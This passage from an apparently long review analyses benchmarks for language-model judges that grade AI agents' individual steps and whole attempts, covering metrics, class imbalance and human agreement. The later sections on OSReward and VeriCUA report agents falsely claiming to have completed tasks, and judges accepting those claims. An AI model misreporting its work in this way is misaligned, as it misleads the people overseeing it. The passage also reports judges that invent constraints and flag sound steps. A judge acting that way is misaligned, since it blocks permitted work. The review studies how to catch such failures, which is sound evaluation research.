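Li and colleagues had 445 pairs left for testing after training. On that many pairs, guessing would score between about 45% and 55% nineteen times out of twenty, so the many models that struggled to pass 55% may have had almost no ability at the task. A high pairwise score also depends on how bad the wrong actions are. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains judges of tool calls, adapted an existing set of pairs because strong reward models could spot the wrong calls in it too easily. A judge that scores 90% on one set of pairs can therefore be worse than a judge that scores 70% on another.

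### When errors are rare

About 500 of the 5,634 steps in CUAStepBench are wrong. A judge that answers "correct" every time would be about 91% accurate without finding a single error, so Wan and colleagues report F1 on error steps instead. The table below compares their results with those of two judges that don't look at the steps. Among the judges they tested, CUAJudge and OS-Themis are existing systems for judging whole attempts, to which Wan and colleagues added a prompt for labelling steps. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming exactly 500 errors.

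| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | none | 0 | 0 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Always "wrong" | 8.9 | 100 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 50.0 |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 86.2 | 53.7 |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 | 91.7 | 56.0 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 | 90.4 | 64.5 |
| SeekJudge, larger models | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 90.9 | 69.3 |

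The judge with the best F1 is slightly less accurate than one that never flags a step, because it raises about 227 false alarms while catching 215 errors. Most people would still prefer it, since a false alarm may only mean checking a step again. A judge that flags every step gets an F1 of 16.3, so the baseline for F1 is above zero. OS-Themis scores below 16.3, although its flags are correct about twice as often as random flags would be.

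F1 also depends on the share of wrong steps in the benchmark. If the last judge in the table kept its recall of 43% and its false-alarm rate of about 4% on a benchmark where half the steps are wrong, its F1 would rise from 46 to 58, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 69. It is therefore unsafe to compare F1 scores from CUAStepBench with results on CUARewardBench, where 164 of the 346 labelled actions are bad.

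Leniency is easier to see with such an even split. One judge tested there, GUI-OWL-32B, accepted 89.0% of the good actions but caught only 26.8% of the bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. *CUARewardBench* treats good actions as the positive class, so its recall is the 89.0% and its specificity is the 26.8%. Under CUAStepBench's definition, the 26.8% would be recall.

The imbalance in AgentProcessBench is milder but still matters. About 63% of all steps are +1, estimated from the average lengths and label shares that Fan and colleagues publish. A judge that always answers +1 would beat eight of the eleven open-source models they tested. On BFCL alone the figure is about 77%, and only three of the 20 judges score higher, one of them by less than a point. The models that score lower may still be useful, because they do flag some errors, but their step accuracy can't show this.

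The definition of "F1" varies. On ProcessBench, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the judge finds the first mistake in a faulty solution, and how often it recognises a sound solution as sound. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), PRMBench takes the arithmetic mean of an F1 for faulty solutions and an F1 for sound ones. Wan and colleagues use a third measure, the F1 on error steps.

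First-error accuracy gives a judge a point for every error-free attempt it leaves alone, so even a judge that never flags anything can earn points. On the HotpotQA attempts, LLaMA-3.1-8B labelled only 34.6% of the steps correctly but scored 53.6% on first errors. A judge that called nearly every step neutral would produce this pattern, since it would be wrong about most steps but would never raise a false alarm. ProcessBench's version fixes this weakness by giving zero to a judge that never flags anything.

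### Averages over unequal attempts

Suppose two agents both make their first mistake at step 5 of a hard task. One gives up immediately, so four of its five steps are correct, or 80%. The other takes seven more steps that all depend on the mistake. The error-propagation rule counts those steps as wrong too, so only four of its twelve steps are correct, or 33%. The higher percentage doesn't make the first agent better. The smallest Qwen3 model got its high share of correct steps by giving up early in this way.

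This also distorts judges' scores. A judge that always answers +1 would get 80% on the short attempt and 33% on the long one, so its step accuracy depends on how soon the agents in the benchmark tend to give up. First-error accuracy is calculated the same way for both attempts, regardless of their length.

Pooling the steps also gives one τ²-Bench conversation about as much weight as four HotpotQA questions. In thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a pooled step accuracy of 72.8% and GPT-5.2 has 71.0%. If the four sources count equally, both score 70.8%. Equal weighting also lowers the score of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which does much better on the two sources with long attempts, from 52.3% to 45.9%.

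The better average depends on how the judge will be used. Pooling suits someone for whom every wrong label counts, while equal weights are better when the kind of task the judge will face isn't yet known. *ToolRM* reports both kinds of average for its nine groups of pairs, which seems sensible.

Length still matters when every attempt has equal weight. When Fan and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of attempts in each source, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. A benchmark of short attempts will therefore overstate a judge's accuracy on long ones, whichever measure it reports.

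### How close the best judges are to people

Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode has the best step accuracy on AgentProcessBench, 81.6%. Annotators working without model suggestions reached 84.06% on 100 attempts. This comparison doesn't establish that the judge is within three points of the best possible score, or that the remaining disagreement is mostly noise in the labels.

The gap is too small to measure with this sample. A hundred attempts contain roughly 850 steps, which would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points if every step were an independent test. The true margin is wider, because one disagreement about an early error can change the labels of all the steps that depend on it. The judge's figure also comes from all 1,000 attempts rather than from the same 100. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, recommends reporting confidence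 intervals and analysing where annotators disagree. Both would help here. Similar totals would hide different abilities if people mostly differed over neutral steps while the judge mostly missed errors.

Human agreement isn't a ceiling in any strict sense, either. Suppose that two annotators each mislabel a fraction $e$ of steps, independently, and that a step is simply right or wrong. They agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so their agreement is

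$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

whereas a perfect judge agrees with either of them on $1-e$ of the steps. With $e = 0.1$, the annotators agree with each other 82% of the time and with the perfect judge 90% of the time. Disagreement between two people contains the mistakes of both, and a judge without mistakes of its own meets only one person's.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators applied the same rule with random noise, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58, and the model's F1 against them averaged 0.67. The model could fall below the annotators when it lacked an important enough part of the information they used. Agreement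 between annotators also predicted the model's performance to some extent (a correlation of 0.48), so low agreement is still a warning sign.

The formula suggests that 84% agreement on AgentProcessBench would correspond to about 9% mistaken labels from each annotator, and that a perfect judge would score about 91%. A perfect judge could score higher than that, because the annotators discussed their disagreements and presumably removed some mistakes. However, mistakes may not be independent. If a tool's output is easy to misread, people and models may misread it in the same way, and a judge can gain points by sharing the annotators' errors.

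There is no human figure to compare with Gemini's 65.8% on first errors. Fan and colleagues report how often the new annotators matched single labels, not how often they picked the same first error, which is harder. If the first error is at step 5, two people have to agree on five steps in a row. At 84% agreement per step, with independent disagreements, they would do so only 42% of the time. The actual rate must be higher, since a disagreement between 0 and +1 doesn't change which step is the first error, and disagreements tend to cluster. But it could easily be well below 84%, so the 65.8% doesn't show how far the judge is from human performance.

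CUAStepBench allows a cleaner comparison between a human and the judges, though only for whole attempts. The outside expert had an F1 of 82.2, and Codex, the best judge, had 77.9 on the same attempts. The human score comes from one expert who went through a set of deliberately hard cases once.

### What the scores leave out

Many judges produce a number rather than a label, so someone must choose the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, sets the threshold for each field using 20 sound and 20 flawed solutions. A threshold chosen on such an even mix may flag far too many correct steps where errors are rare. It also treats a step scored just above it the same as one scored far above it.

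The area under the ROC curve avoids the threshold by measuring how often the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. For SeekJudge-9B's scores of whole attempts, Wan and colleagues report 0.81 on their own benchmark and 0.94 on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent attempts. Because this measures only ranking, a judge could rank well and still give a score of 0.9 to steps that are right half the time.

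A judge could also decline to answer when it is unsure. *CUARewardBench* combined three votes from two models and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Its "good" verdicts were right 81.7% of the time and its "bad" verdicts 85.1%, both well above any single model. But by the published rates, it gave a verdict on only about 45% of the actions and caught 24% of the bad ones. Plain accuracy counts every abstention as a mistake, so it comes out at 37.3% even though the judge is usually right when it answers.

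An average score also doesn't show whether a judge would give the same verdict on a step if it were run again. Two judges may both score 80%, one by failing on the same fifth of the steps every time and the other by failing on a different fifth each time. A majority vote over several runs would help only the second judge. The team's results imply that two runs of GLM-4.5V with the same prompt disagreed on about 15% of the actions.

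Codex outscores SeekJudge-9B on whole attempts, 77.9 to 74.2, but Wan and colleagues put its cost two orders of magnitude higher. The extra cost may be worthwhile for auditing a few hundred attempts, but reinforcement learning needs verdicts on many thousands. Slow verdicts also delay training. When SeekJudge ran only after each attempt had ended, training overhead averaged 18.3 seconds per round of interaction, most of it spent waiting for verdicts. Wan and colleagues cut this to 7.9 seconds by having the judge process the early steps while the agent was still working.

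Some judges can't score a step until they have the rest of the trajectory. *GPRM* (2026) describes a model that scores a step partly by checking whether later steps make reasonable use of it. To compare two possible next actions, the system has to continue each of them to the end of the task. For a mathematical proof this takes only computation, but the airline's agent would have to book both flights, or have a reliable simulation of the booking system, before the judge could compare them.

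## Locating faulty steps and recognising useful exploration

A judge needs the context of a tool call to grade it. Suppose an airline's system allows flight changes only before check-in. If an agent checks a customer in at step 2 and tries to change her flight at step 4, it will get an error, although the identical call would have worked at step 1. The call looks fine on its own, so the judge has to apply the airline's rule to the earlier check-in to detect the mistake.

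Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment before step $t$, such as which flights the customer holds or which folder is open. Each tool has preconditions, which are facts that must be true in $s_t$ for a call to work. A successful call may change the state to $s_{t+1}$. The judge has to infer $s_t$ from the history $h_t$, because it has no direct access to the state, and it has to get the preconditions from the tools' descriptions.

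The file-copying case in ToolPRMBench has a precondition of this kind, because the copy tool works only within the current directory. The correct action changes directory and copies nothing, so a judge that matches actions to the user's words will probably prefer the invalid copy command. Li and colleagues conclude that tool-using agents often understand what the user wants but fail on low-level constraints like this one.

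### Results for 20 judges

Fan and colleagues gave 20 language models the same instructions, the tool definitions and each complete AgentProcessBench attempt, and asked them to label every step. The table shows the models they tested both with and without a thinking mode. Scores are percentages averaged over all four sources.

| Judge | Step accuracy, ordinary | Step accuracy, thinking | First-error accuracy, ordinary | First-error accuracy, thinking |
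|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 81.6 | 55.0 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4 | 75.9 | 56.8 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2507 version) | 65.0 | 68.5 | 43.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 40.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507 version) | 58.9 | 60.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 58.8 | 38.9 | 44.1 |

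The newest of these models date from the winter of 2025–26. Fan and colleagues name Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode as the best open-source judge, 13 points behind Gemini on judging steps and 14 on finding the first error. They count Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as API models because they ran them through an API, but the developers of both have published the weights. If Kimi counts as open, the gap shrinks to about 6 points on steps and 3 on first errors. Much of the apparent advantage of proprietary models therefore comes from model size.

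Larger models do better less consistently than Fan and colleagues suggest. Among the LLaMA models, step accuracy rises from 35.3% at 3 billion parameters to 52.3% at 8 billion, but only to 54.4% at 70 billion, and on the τ²-Bench conversations the 70-billion model does worse than the 8-billion one. The newer 4-billion Qwen3 beats the older 8-billion version on both measures in ordinary mode. Size matters more on hard tasks. In ordinary mode, Gemini's step accuracy is 3 points lower on the harder GAIA questions than on the HotpotQA ones, while the older Qwen3-4B's is 23 points lower.

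Thinking improves every judge in the table on steps, and it usually helps more with first errors. Excluding GPT-5.2, the average gain is about 3 points on steps and nearly 6 on first errors. Judges without thinking also reason in writing, because the instructions require every judge to discuss each step before giving its labels, so these gains are in addition to any benefit from that discussion. Gemini gains most on first errors. Its performance also drops sharply on the longest attempts without thinking, but stays fairly stable with it.

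GPT-5.2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation, doesn't fit the pattern. It scores 74.8% on steps and 61.1% on first errors, ahead of GPT-5.2-Thinking on both. Its whole advantage comes from the two multi-turn sources, BFCL and τ²-Bench. On BFCL it finds the first error in 58.0% of attempts, against 44.4% for the thinking version, which is slightly ahead on HotpotQA and GAIA. Fan and colleagues suspect that chat tuning teaches a model the dynamics of dialogue and that current thinking models are better suited to complex single-turn problems. This would be a weak explanation for thinking models in general, because Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek all find more first errors on BFCL and τ²-Bench with thinking enabled.

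Judges may also be too strict. In the error analysis, some judges overthink, reading rules too broadly or inventing constraints, and so mark good steps as wrong. This lowers accuracy most on BFCL, where about 77% of steps are correct. GPT-5.2-Thinking labels only 64.9% of the steps there correctly.

*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) compares several newer judges with human labels under nearly the same three-label scheme and error-propagation rule. GPT-5.5 agreed with the labels most often, followed by GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash trailed. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched GPT-5.4 at naming the type of error. The attempts and labels differ from those in the table above, so the results can't be added to it, but small models still seem to struggle with step labels.

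### Tracing a failure to its first cause

All but one of the 20 judges have a lower average score for locating the first error than for judging individual steps. Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake leads to later ones, and that recognising the later steps as wrong is easier than finding the first error. Where the first error occurs depends on the task. On HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors come at step 1, often because the agent formats a tool call wrongly or has no workable search plan. On τ²-Bench, they tend to come later, when the agent breaks a company rule or misunderstands something the customer has just added.

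The error-propagation rule also makes a judge's own mistakes more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly marks the booking lookup at step 2 as an error. The rule then requires it to mark down every step that relies on the lookup, so it makes ten misjudgements instead of one.

In *AgentEval* (2026), by contrast, the judge scores the agent's plan against the user's request and each later step in light of the input it received. A later step counts as a local failure if it makes a flaw in its input worse, but not if it handles the flaw well. The judge sees the outputs of earlier steps but not their scores, so those scores cannot influence it. It would probably pass the accurate email about the overpriced flight, which AgentProcessBench marks −1. Someone repairing the agent needs AgentEval's kind of verdict, because there is nothing to fix in the email.

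The first error may also be harmless. *AgentAtlas* (2026) uses the "critical step", the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. When the airline's agent searched for Sunday flights by mistake and then corrected itself, it made a first error but took no critical step. To find a critical step, a judge has to estimate whether the agent could still have recovered, and the record of a failed attempt may not show this. The paper lists a system, AgentRx, that locates critical steps 23.6 percentage points more often than a prompted baseline.

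Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, tested newer judges on 30 AgentProcessBench attempts from BFCL and τ²-Bench. From each attempt they took the first tool call that begins a sequence of −1 labels and the closest earlier tool call labelled +1. They asked the judges whether each step was wrong, allowed "cannot decide" as an answer, and counted a step as flagged only if the judge answered yes in two separate runs.

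| Judge | Wrong steps flagged (of 30), record ends at the step | Wrong steps flagged, full record | Correct steps flagged (of 30), record ends at the step | Correct steps flagged, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Even with the full record, the best of these judges misses 8 of the 30 wrong steps. When the five judges can see what happened next, their false alarms together fall from 34 to 17, but the number of errors they catch also falls slightly, from 99 to 92. Later events apparently help judges more in recognising that a suspicious-looking step was sound than in spotting a bad one. In contrast, the computer-use judges in *CUARewardBench* were more lenient before they saw the consequences. The new sample is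 small, and the judges differed in their settings as well as in the underlying model, so gaps of two or three steps between them mean little.

These figures come from a corrected version of the test. In the original, the software that prepared the records copied the agent's messages and the tools' replies but dropped every tool call, which left 53 of the 60 steps blank. Claude Opus 5 declined to decide at least once on every record that ended at a blank step. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank wrong steps, but also 22 of the 27 blank correct ones. Qwen3.6-27B flagged 19 of the blank wrong steps and 17 of the blank correct ones. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and neither shows whether the judge saw the action. Xia and colleagues recommend checking the records directly against their source.

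### Searches that find nothing

A search that finds nothing can deserve any of the three labels. If the agent looks for a customer's booking under her surname and finds nothing, the search was reasonable and gets 0. Repeating the same search is a mistake and gets −1. But if the customer asked whether any partner airline flies on Saturday, and the agent has already ruled out all but one, finding no flights with the last partner confirms that the answer is no and gets +1. The tool returns no results in all three cases, so the judge has to work out why the agent was searching and what it already knew.

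Fan and colleagues broke down errors by label for two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode. Neutral steps were the hardest for both to label, which they attribute to the delay before a step's value becomes clear. Both judges gave +1 too often, to neutral and wrong steps alike. Qwen did this more, and Fan and colleagues give that as the main reason for its lower accuracy.

It is reasonable for a judge to lean towards +1 when unsure, because about 63% of all steps are +1. Only about 5% are neutral, estimated from the published label shares and average lengths. A judge could get every neutral step wrong and still reach about 95% step accuracy, so that score barely measures whether it recognises useful exploration. A separate accuracy figure for neutral steps would help anyone who plans to use the labels as rewards.

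A judge's instructions can also remove the distinction between faulty steps and useful exploration. In a study of judges' explanations, described below, the prompt required judges to report an error whenever a step was inefficient or unnecessary, and offered no neutral label. One judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step in a coding task before the agent had a chance to finish.

### Judges trained on mathematics or web tasks

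ToolPRMBench sets a simpler task than AgentProcessBench, since a judge only has to pick the better of two actions. Li and colleagues tested commercial models, open models and existing process reward models (PRMs), and the table shows a selection of their results. The average weights the four sources equally, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
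|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 42.4 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| Llemma-7B PRM (maths) | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (maths) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
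| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (maths) | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B (web) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

The commercial models date from 2025. All four PRMs average close to 50%, and Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics or web navigation doesn't transfer directly to tool use. That fits the ProcessBench results. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) notes that trained PRMs did worse there than prompted models on problems unlike those they had trained on.

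The PRMs are weak partly because they are small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The general models of that size in the table average 44.8% and 53.7%, so comparing the PRMs with GPT-5 exaggerates the harm done by the wrong training. A fairer conclusion is that step training in another field gave the PRMs no visible advantage over general models of similar size.

The PRMs can also average 50% without guessing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B picks the correct action in 67.0% of the 130 ToolSandbox pairs but only 29.7% of the 118 GTA pairs, where guessing would almost always score between 41% and 59%. It must be responding to something in the actions, perhaps their length or wording, that goes with the correct action in ToolSandbox and the wrong one in GTA. This is worse for a user than random choice because the judge will repeat the same mistake.

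### The BFCL pairs

On the BFCL pairs, 13 of the 14 judges that Li and colleagues hadn't trained score below the 50% expected from guessing. With 111 pairs, GPT-5's 44.1% could be due to chance, but Qwen3-4B's 30.1% is too low for that. So many low scores suggest that the wrong action in these pairs often looks better to judges than the right one. Larger Qwen3 models score higher on the other three sources, but not on BFCL.

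The result is odd because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped verify the labels. Unless most of the BFCL pairs had split votes and went to people, GPT-5 must have approved many labels that it later contradicted as a judge.

The model that wrote the BFCL labels received the possible answer to the task, the result of running the agent's calls and any error message, whereas the judges received the tool descriptions, the history and the two actions. Li and colleagues describe the verifiers as judging from the history and mention no answer key. A judge may be unable to work out a label that depends on the answer key.

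Missing information would push scores towards 50%, though, not below it. How Li and colleagues collected the pairs could account for the rest. In online sampling, the wrong action is one that an agent chose, so it probably looks natural to other language models too. But this can't be the full explanation, because ToolSandbox pairs also come from online sampling and GPT-5 gets 83.7% of those right.

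Widespread labelling mistakes seem less likely. About 36 of the 100 verified pairs that people checked probably came from BFCL. Even if all four disagreements were among them, people agreed with roughly 89% of those labels. This agreement is reassuring only if the checkers didn't know which action was labelled "correct". The file-copying case is also from BFCL, and the tool's description does settle the answer there.

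A simple test would be to show the verifiers the same pairs again, unlabelled and in random order, with and without the answer key. Until somebody does this, the BFCL pairs are a poor basis for comparing judges. When those pairs are excluded, the three commercial models average 84% to 85%, and all three beat the judge that Li and colleagues trained, which leads their full table. The maths and web PRMs still average only 50% to 55%, so their failure to transfer doesn't depend on the BFCL pairs.

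### Whether the explanation is right

A judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason. Suppose it flags the 140-dollar booking and gives the reason as "the customer asked for Friday". Its verdict would be scored as fully correct on every measure described so far, but a developer who believed the explanation would look for a fault in how the agent reads dates.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) checked explanations directly. They ran two open-weight agents on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and ran one of those agents on data-science coding tasks from DA-Code. Three judges then examined each step separately, seeing only what had happened up to that point. Each judge wrote a short critique of the step, then said whether it contained an error. Two of the judges were GPT-OSS-120B, at high and low reasoning effort.

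Three data scientists with over ten years' experience reviewed each flag alongside the complete attempt. They could call it "spot on", correctly located but poorly reasoned, or a flag the judge should not have raised. On 15 attempts that all three reviewed, Krippendorff's α was 0.78. Like Cohen's κ, this measure corrects agreement for chance, but it works for more than two people.

| Judge | Flags | Right location | Right location and reason |
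|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 362 (84%) | 250 (58%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 266 (59%) | 157 (35%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 (87%) | 148 (60%) |
| All three | 1,131 | 844 (75%) | 555 (49%) |

Of the 844 flags in the right place, 555 also gave the right reason, so about a third had a wrong explanation. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning. More reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS-120B with both locating errors and explaining them. It located about a hundred more real errors while raising fewer flags in total.

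The reviewers saw only steps that a judge had flagged, so the percentages allow a comparison between judges but don't account for errors that every judge missed. Qwen3 has the best percentages partly because it flags fewer steps, and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort made 68% more correctly located flags than Qwen3 on the same attempts. The percentages may also be somewhat too high, because a reviewer who reads a plausible critique before examining the step may be inclined to accept it.

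Pisupati and colleagues also tried using the reviewed critiques to improve an agent. A judge checked each message or action from a GPT-5-mini agent and could trigger one retry, guided by its critique. Giving the judge 20 "spot on" critiques as examples raised the agent's average reward on τ-bench by a small but statistically significant amount. Giving it bad critiques, or a mixture of good and bad, made no significant difference, and neither did putting any of these examples in the agent's instructions. The result needs repeating elsewhere, because it was the only significant one among six comparisons and the examples came from the same set of tasks.

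## Checking an agent's claims against what happened

In the last step of the first flight example, the agent tells the customer that the change cost 60 dollars, although the airline charged her card 140. To mark that step as wrong, a judge has to check the agent's figure against the earlier booking confirmation. This is easy in a five-step text record. It is harder with a computer-use agent, which may take a hundred steps. The confirmation may be a single line in one screenshot, and the agent's notes may describe what was supposed to happen with the booking instead of what did.

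Most tests of whether a judge can check an agent's claims against what happened require a single verdict on the whole attempt. They also partly test step-level judging, because the agent's final report is itself a step, and a judge that accepts a false report has mislabelled that step. However, a judge can correctly reject an attempt without identifying which step went wrong.

The results on CUAStepBench, the only test in this section with step labels, suggest that how well a judge does on individual steps is only loosely related to how well it does on whole attempts. SeekJudge, the judging system by Wan and colleagues, does clearly better on error steps with large models than with its small trained one, but its F1 on whole attempts is almost the same with either (74.9 and 74.2). CUAJudge, running on GPT-5-mini, matches the small version of SeekJudge on steps but scores lower on whole attempts,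 with an F1 of 68.5.

### OSReward's attempts and labels

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of whole computer-use attempts. They collected new attempts because the labels in older collections often come from automatic checks that make mistakes.

Annotators filled Windows, Ubuntu and Android machines with ordinary applications, files and accounts. For web tasks, the agents mostly used live sites. The annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions, of which about 800 passed a check by their colleagues. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then carried out the tasks, taking up to 100 steps per attempt. An automatic filter removed attempts spoiled by network failures, frozen programs or persistent anti-bot blocks, leaving 1,128 attempts.

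Three annotators judged each attempt independently after reading every screenshot, thought and action. All three agreed on 75% of the attempts, and two senior reviewers settled the others by discussion. The reviewers also discarded 109 attempts that still had quality problems. The final set has 1,019 attempts, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed.

Under one labelling rule, an attempt fails if the agent didn't obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even if the answer is right. For example, an airline agent that correctly guessed the price of a flight would fail. The judges receive the same rule in their instructions, so they need to check where an answer came from as well as whether it's right.

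Sun and colleagues also picked out a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Because such cases are more likely to have doubtful labels, senior reviewers re-examined them and corrected 18. They kept a case only if they thought the task itself, rather than careless labelling, had caused the disagreement. About 70% of the hard set are failures, and many of these failures have records that look like those of completed tasks.

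### Failed attempts that pass

Each judge received the instruction, the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots. The table compares seven of the 27 judges with a baseline that rejects everything. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard set | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
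| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 | 57.0 | 86.0 | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.9 | 54.8 | 83.7 | 42.1 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 50.2 |
| Always "fail" | 56.8 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

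On the hard set, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is exactly as accurate as one that rejects every attempt unread. It still shows some ability there, because its balanced accuracy is almost 20 points higher. Plain accuracy on this set mostly rewards strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more than ten points less accurate than Opus 4.8 but less than two points behind it in balanced accuracy. Like CUAStepBench, the hard set doesn't represent everyday attempts. The models tested date from spring 2026 at the latest, and newer ones may do better on it.

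Most of the judges are lenient. Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one among the strongest. A small part of this imbalance arises because the full set has 1.3 failures for every success. In two thirds of all errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the judge accepted the attempt anyway, typically because the agent claimed to have finished.

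Sun and colleagues describe this as the leading error of every judge, but their published rates contradict that for GPT-5.2. On the full set, it wrongly accepted about 45 failures and wrongly rejected about 119 successes. Leniency is common among these models, but a judge can also be much too strict.

The judges caught planning mistakes most easily, such as stopping too early or repeating the same actions, probably because these show up in the agent's written thoughts. Mistakes in clicking or typing were harder to catch, and mistakes in reading the screen were the hardest. This difficulty also matters for step labels. If the agent reads 140 dollars as 40, every later thought will be consistent with the wrong figure, and only the screenshot will show the mistake.

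A better rubric, meaning the list of criteria in a judge's instructions, may reduce leniency. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method that repeatedly revises the rubric's text and selects versions whose verdicts agree better with known outcomes, without changing the judge model. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the false-pass rate was 17.3% with a generic rubric and 11.5% with the tuned one.

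The new rate is about two thirds of the old one (six attempts out of 52, down from nine), not roughly half, as the abstract says. All three changed verdicts were corrections, but three changes are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.248). The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, so the benefit of a tuned rubric may be smaller or larger for a stronger judge.

### How far judges rely on the agent's account

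Sun and colleagues tested what the verdicts depend on by removing or changing one part of the input at a time for twelve of the judges.

| Change to the judge's input | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's thoughts and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Use different screenshots | Less than half a point | 5% to 7% |

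The paper concludes that judges follow the agent's narrative more than the screen, and that this is why a confident but false claim of success fools them. The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because even a judge that wasn't fooled by false claims would do worse without most of the text record of the agent's actions. Besides the agent's opinion of its work, that record includes the text it typed and the buttons it meant to press. In an attempt of fifty steps, it is almost the only information about the first forty-five. On the web, where the last few screenshots may no longer show what the agent typed, removing the text reduced accuracy several times as much.

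A more direct test would leave the actions in place and change only the agent's closing message. If removing "I have completed the booking" from the record stopped many failed attempts from passing, the claim itself would be the cause of those errors. The judges' instructions already warn that the history may incorrectly claim success, so a general warning evidently isn't enough.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, replaced the warning with a rule. Its verifier is a model that investigates an attempt after it has ended. The model first looks around the record or the machine, then lists the requirements, and then chooses checks for those still open. The software around the model classes each piece of evidence as "attested" or "asserted". A file's contents, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action is attested. The agent's completion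 message and a screenshot from before the action are asserted. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look next, but it can't confirm a requirement by itself. In the flight example, the sentence "the change cost 60 dollars" would be a reason to look up the charge.

The verifier is most useful when it can still inspect the machine. On phone tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, it wrongly accepted 7.7% of the failed attempts, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary judge that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Some of this reduction occurred because the verifier made no decision on 18% of attempts, which the comparison counts as rejections. When it did decide, it was right 95.1% of the time. Across AndroidWorld and two desktop environments, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion.

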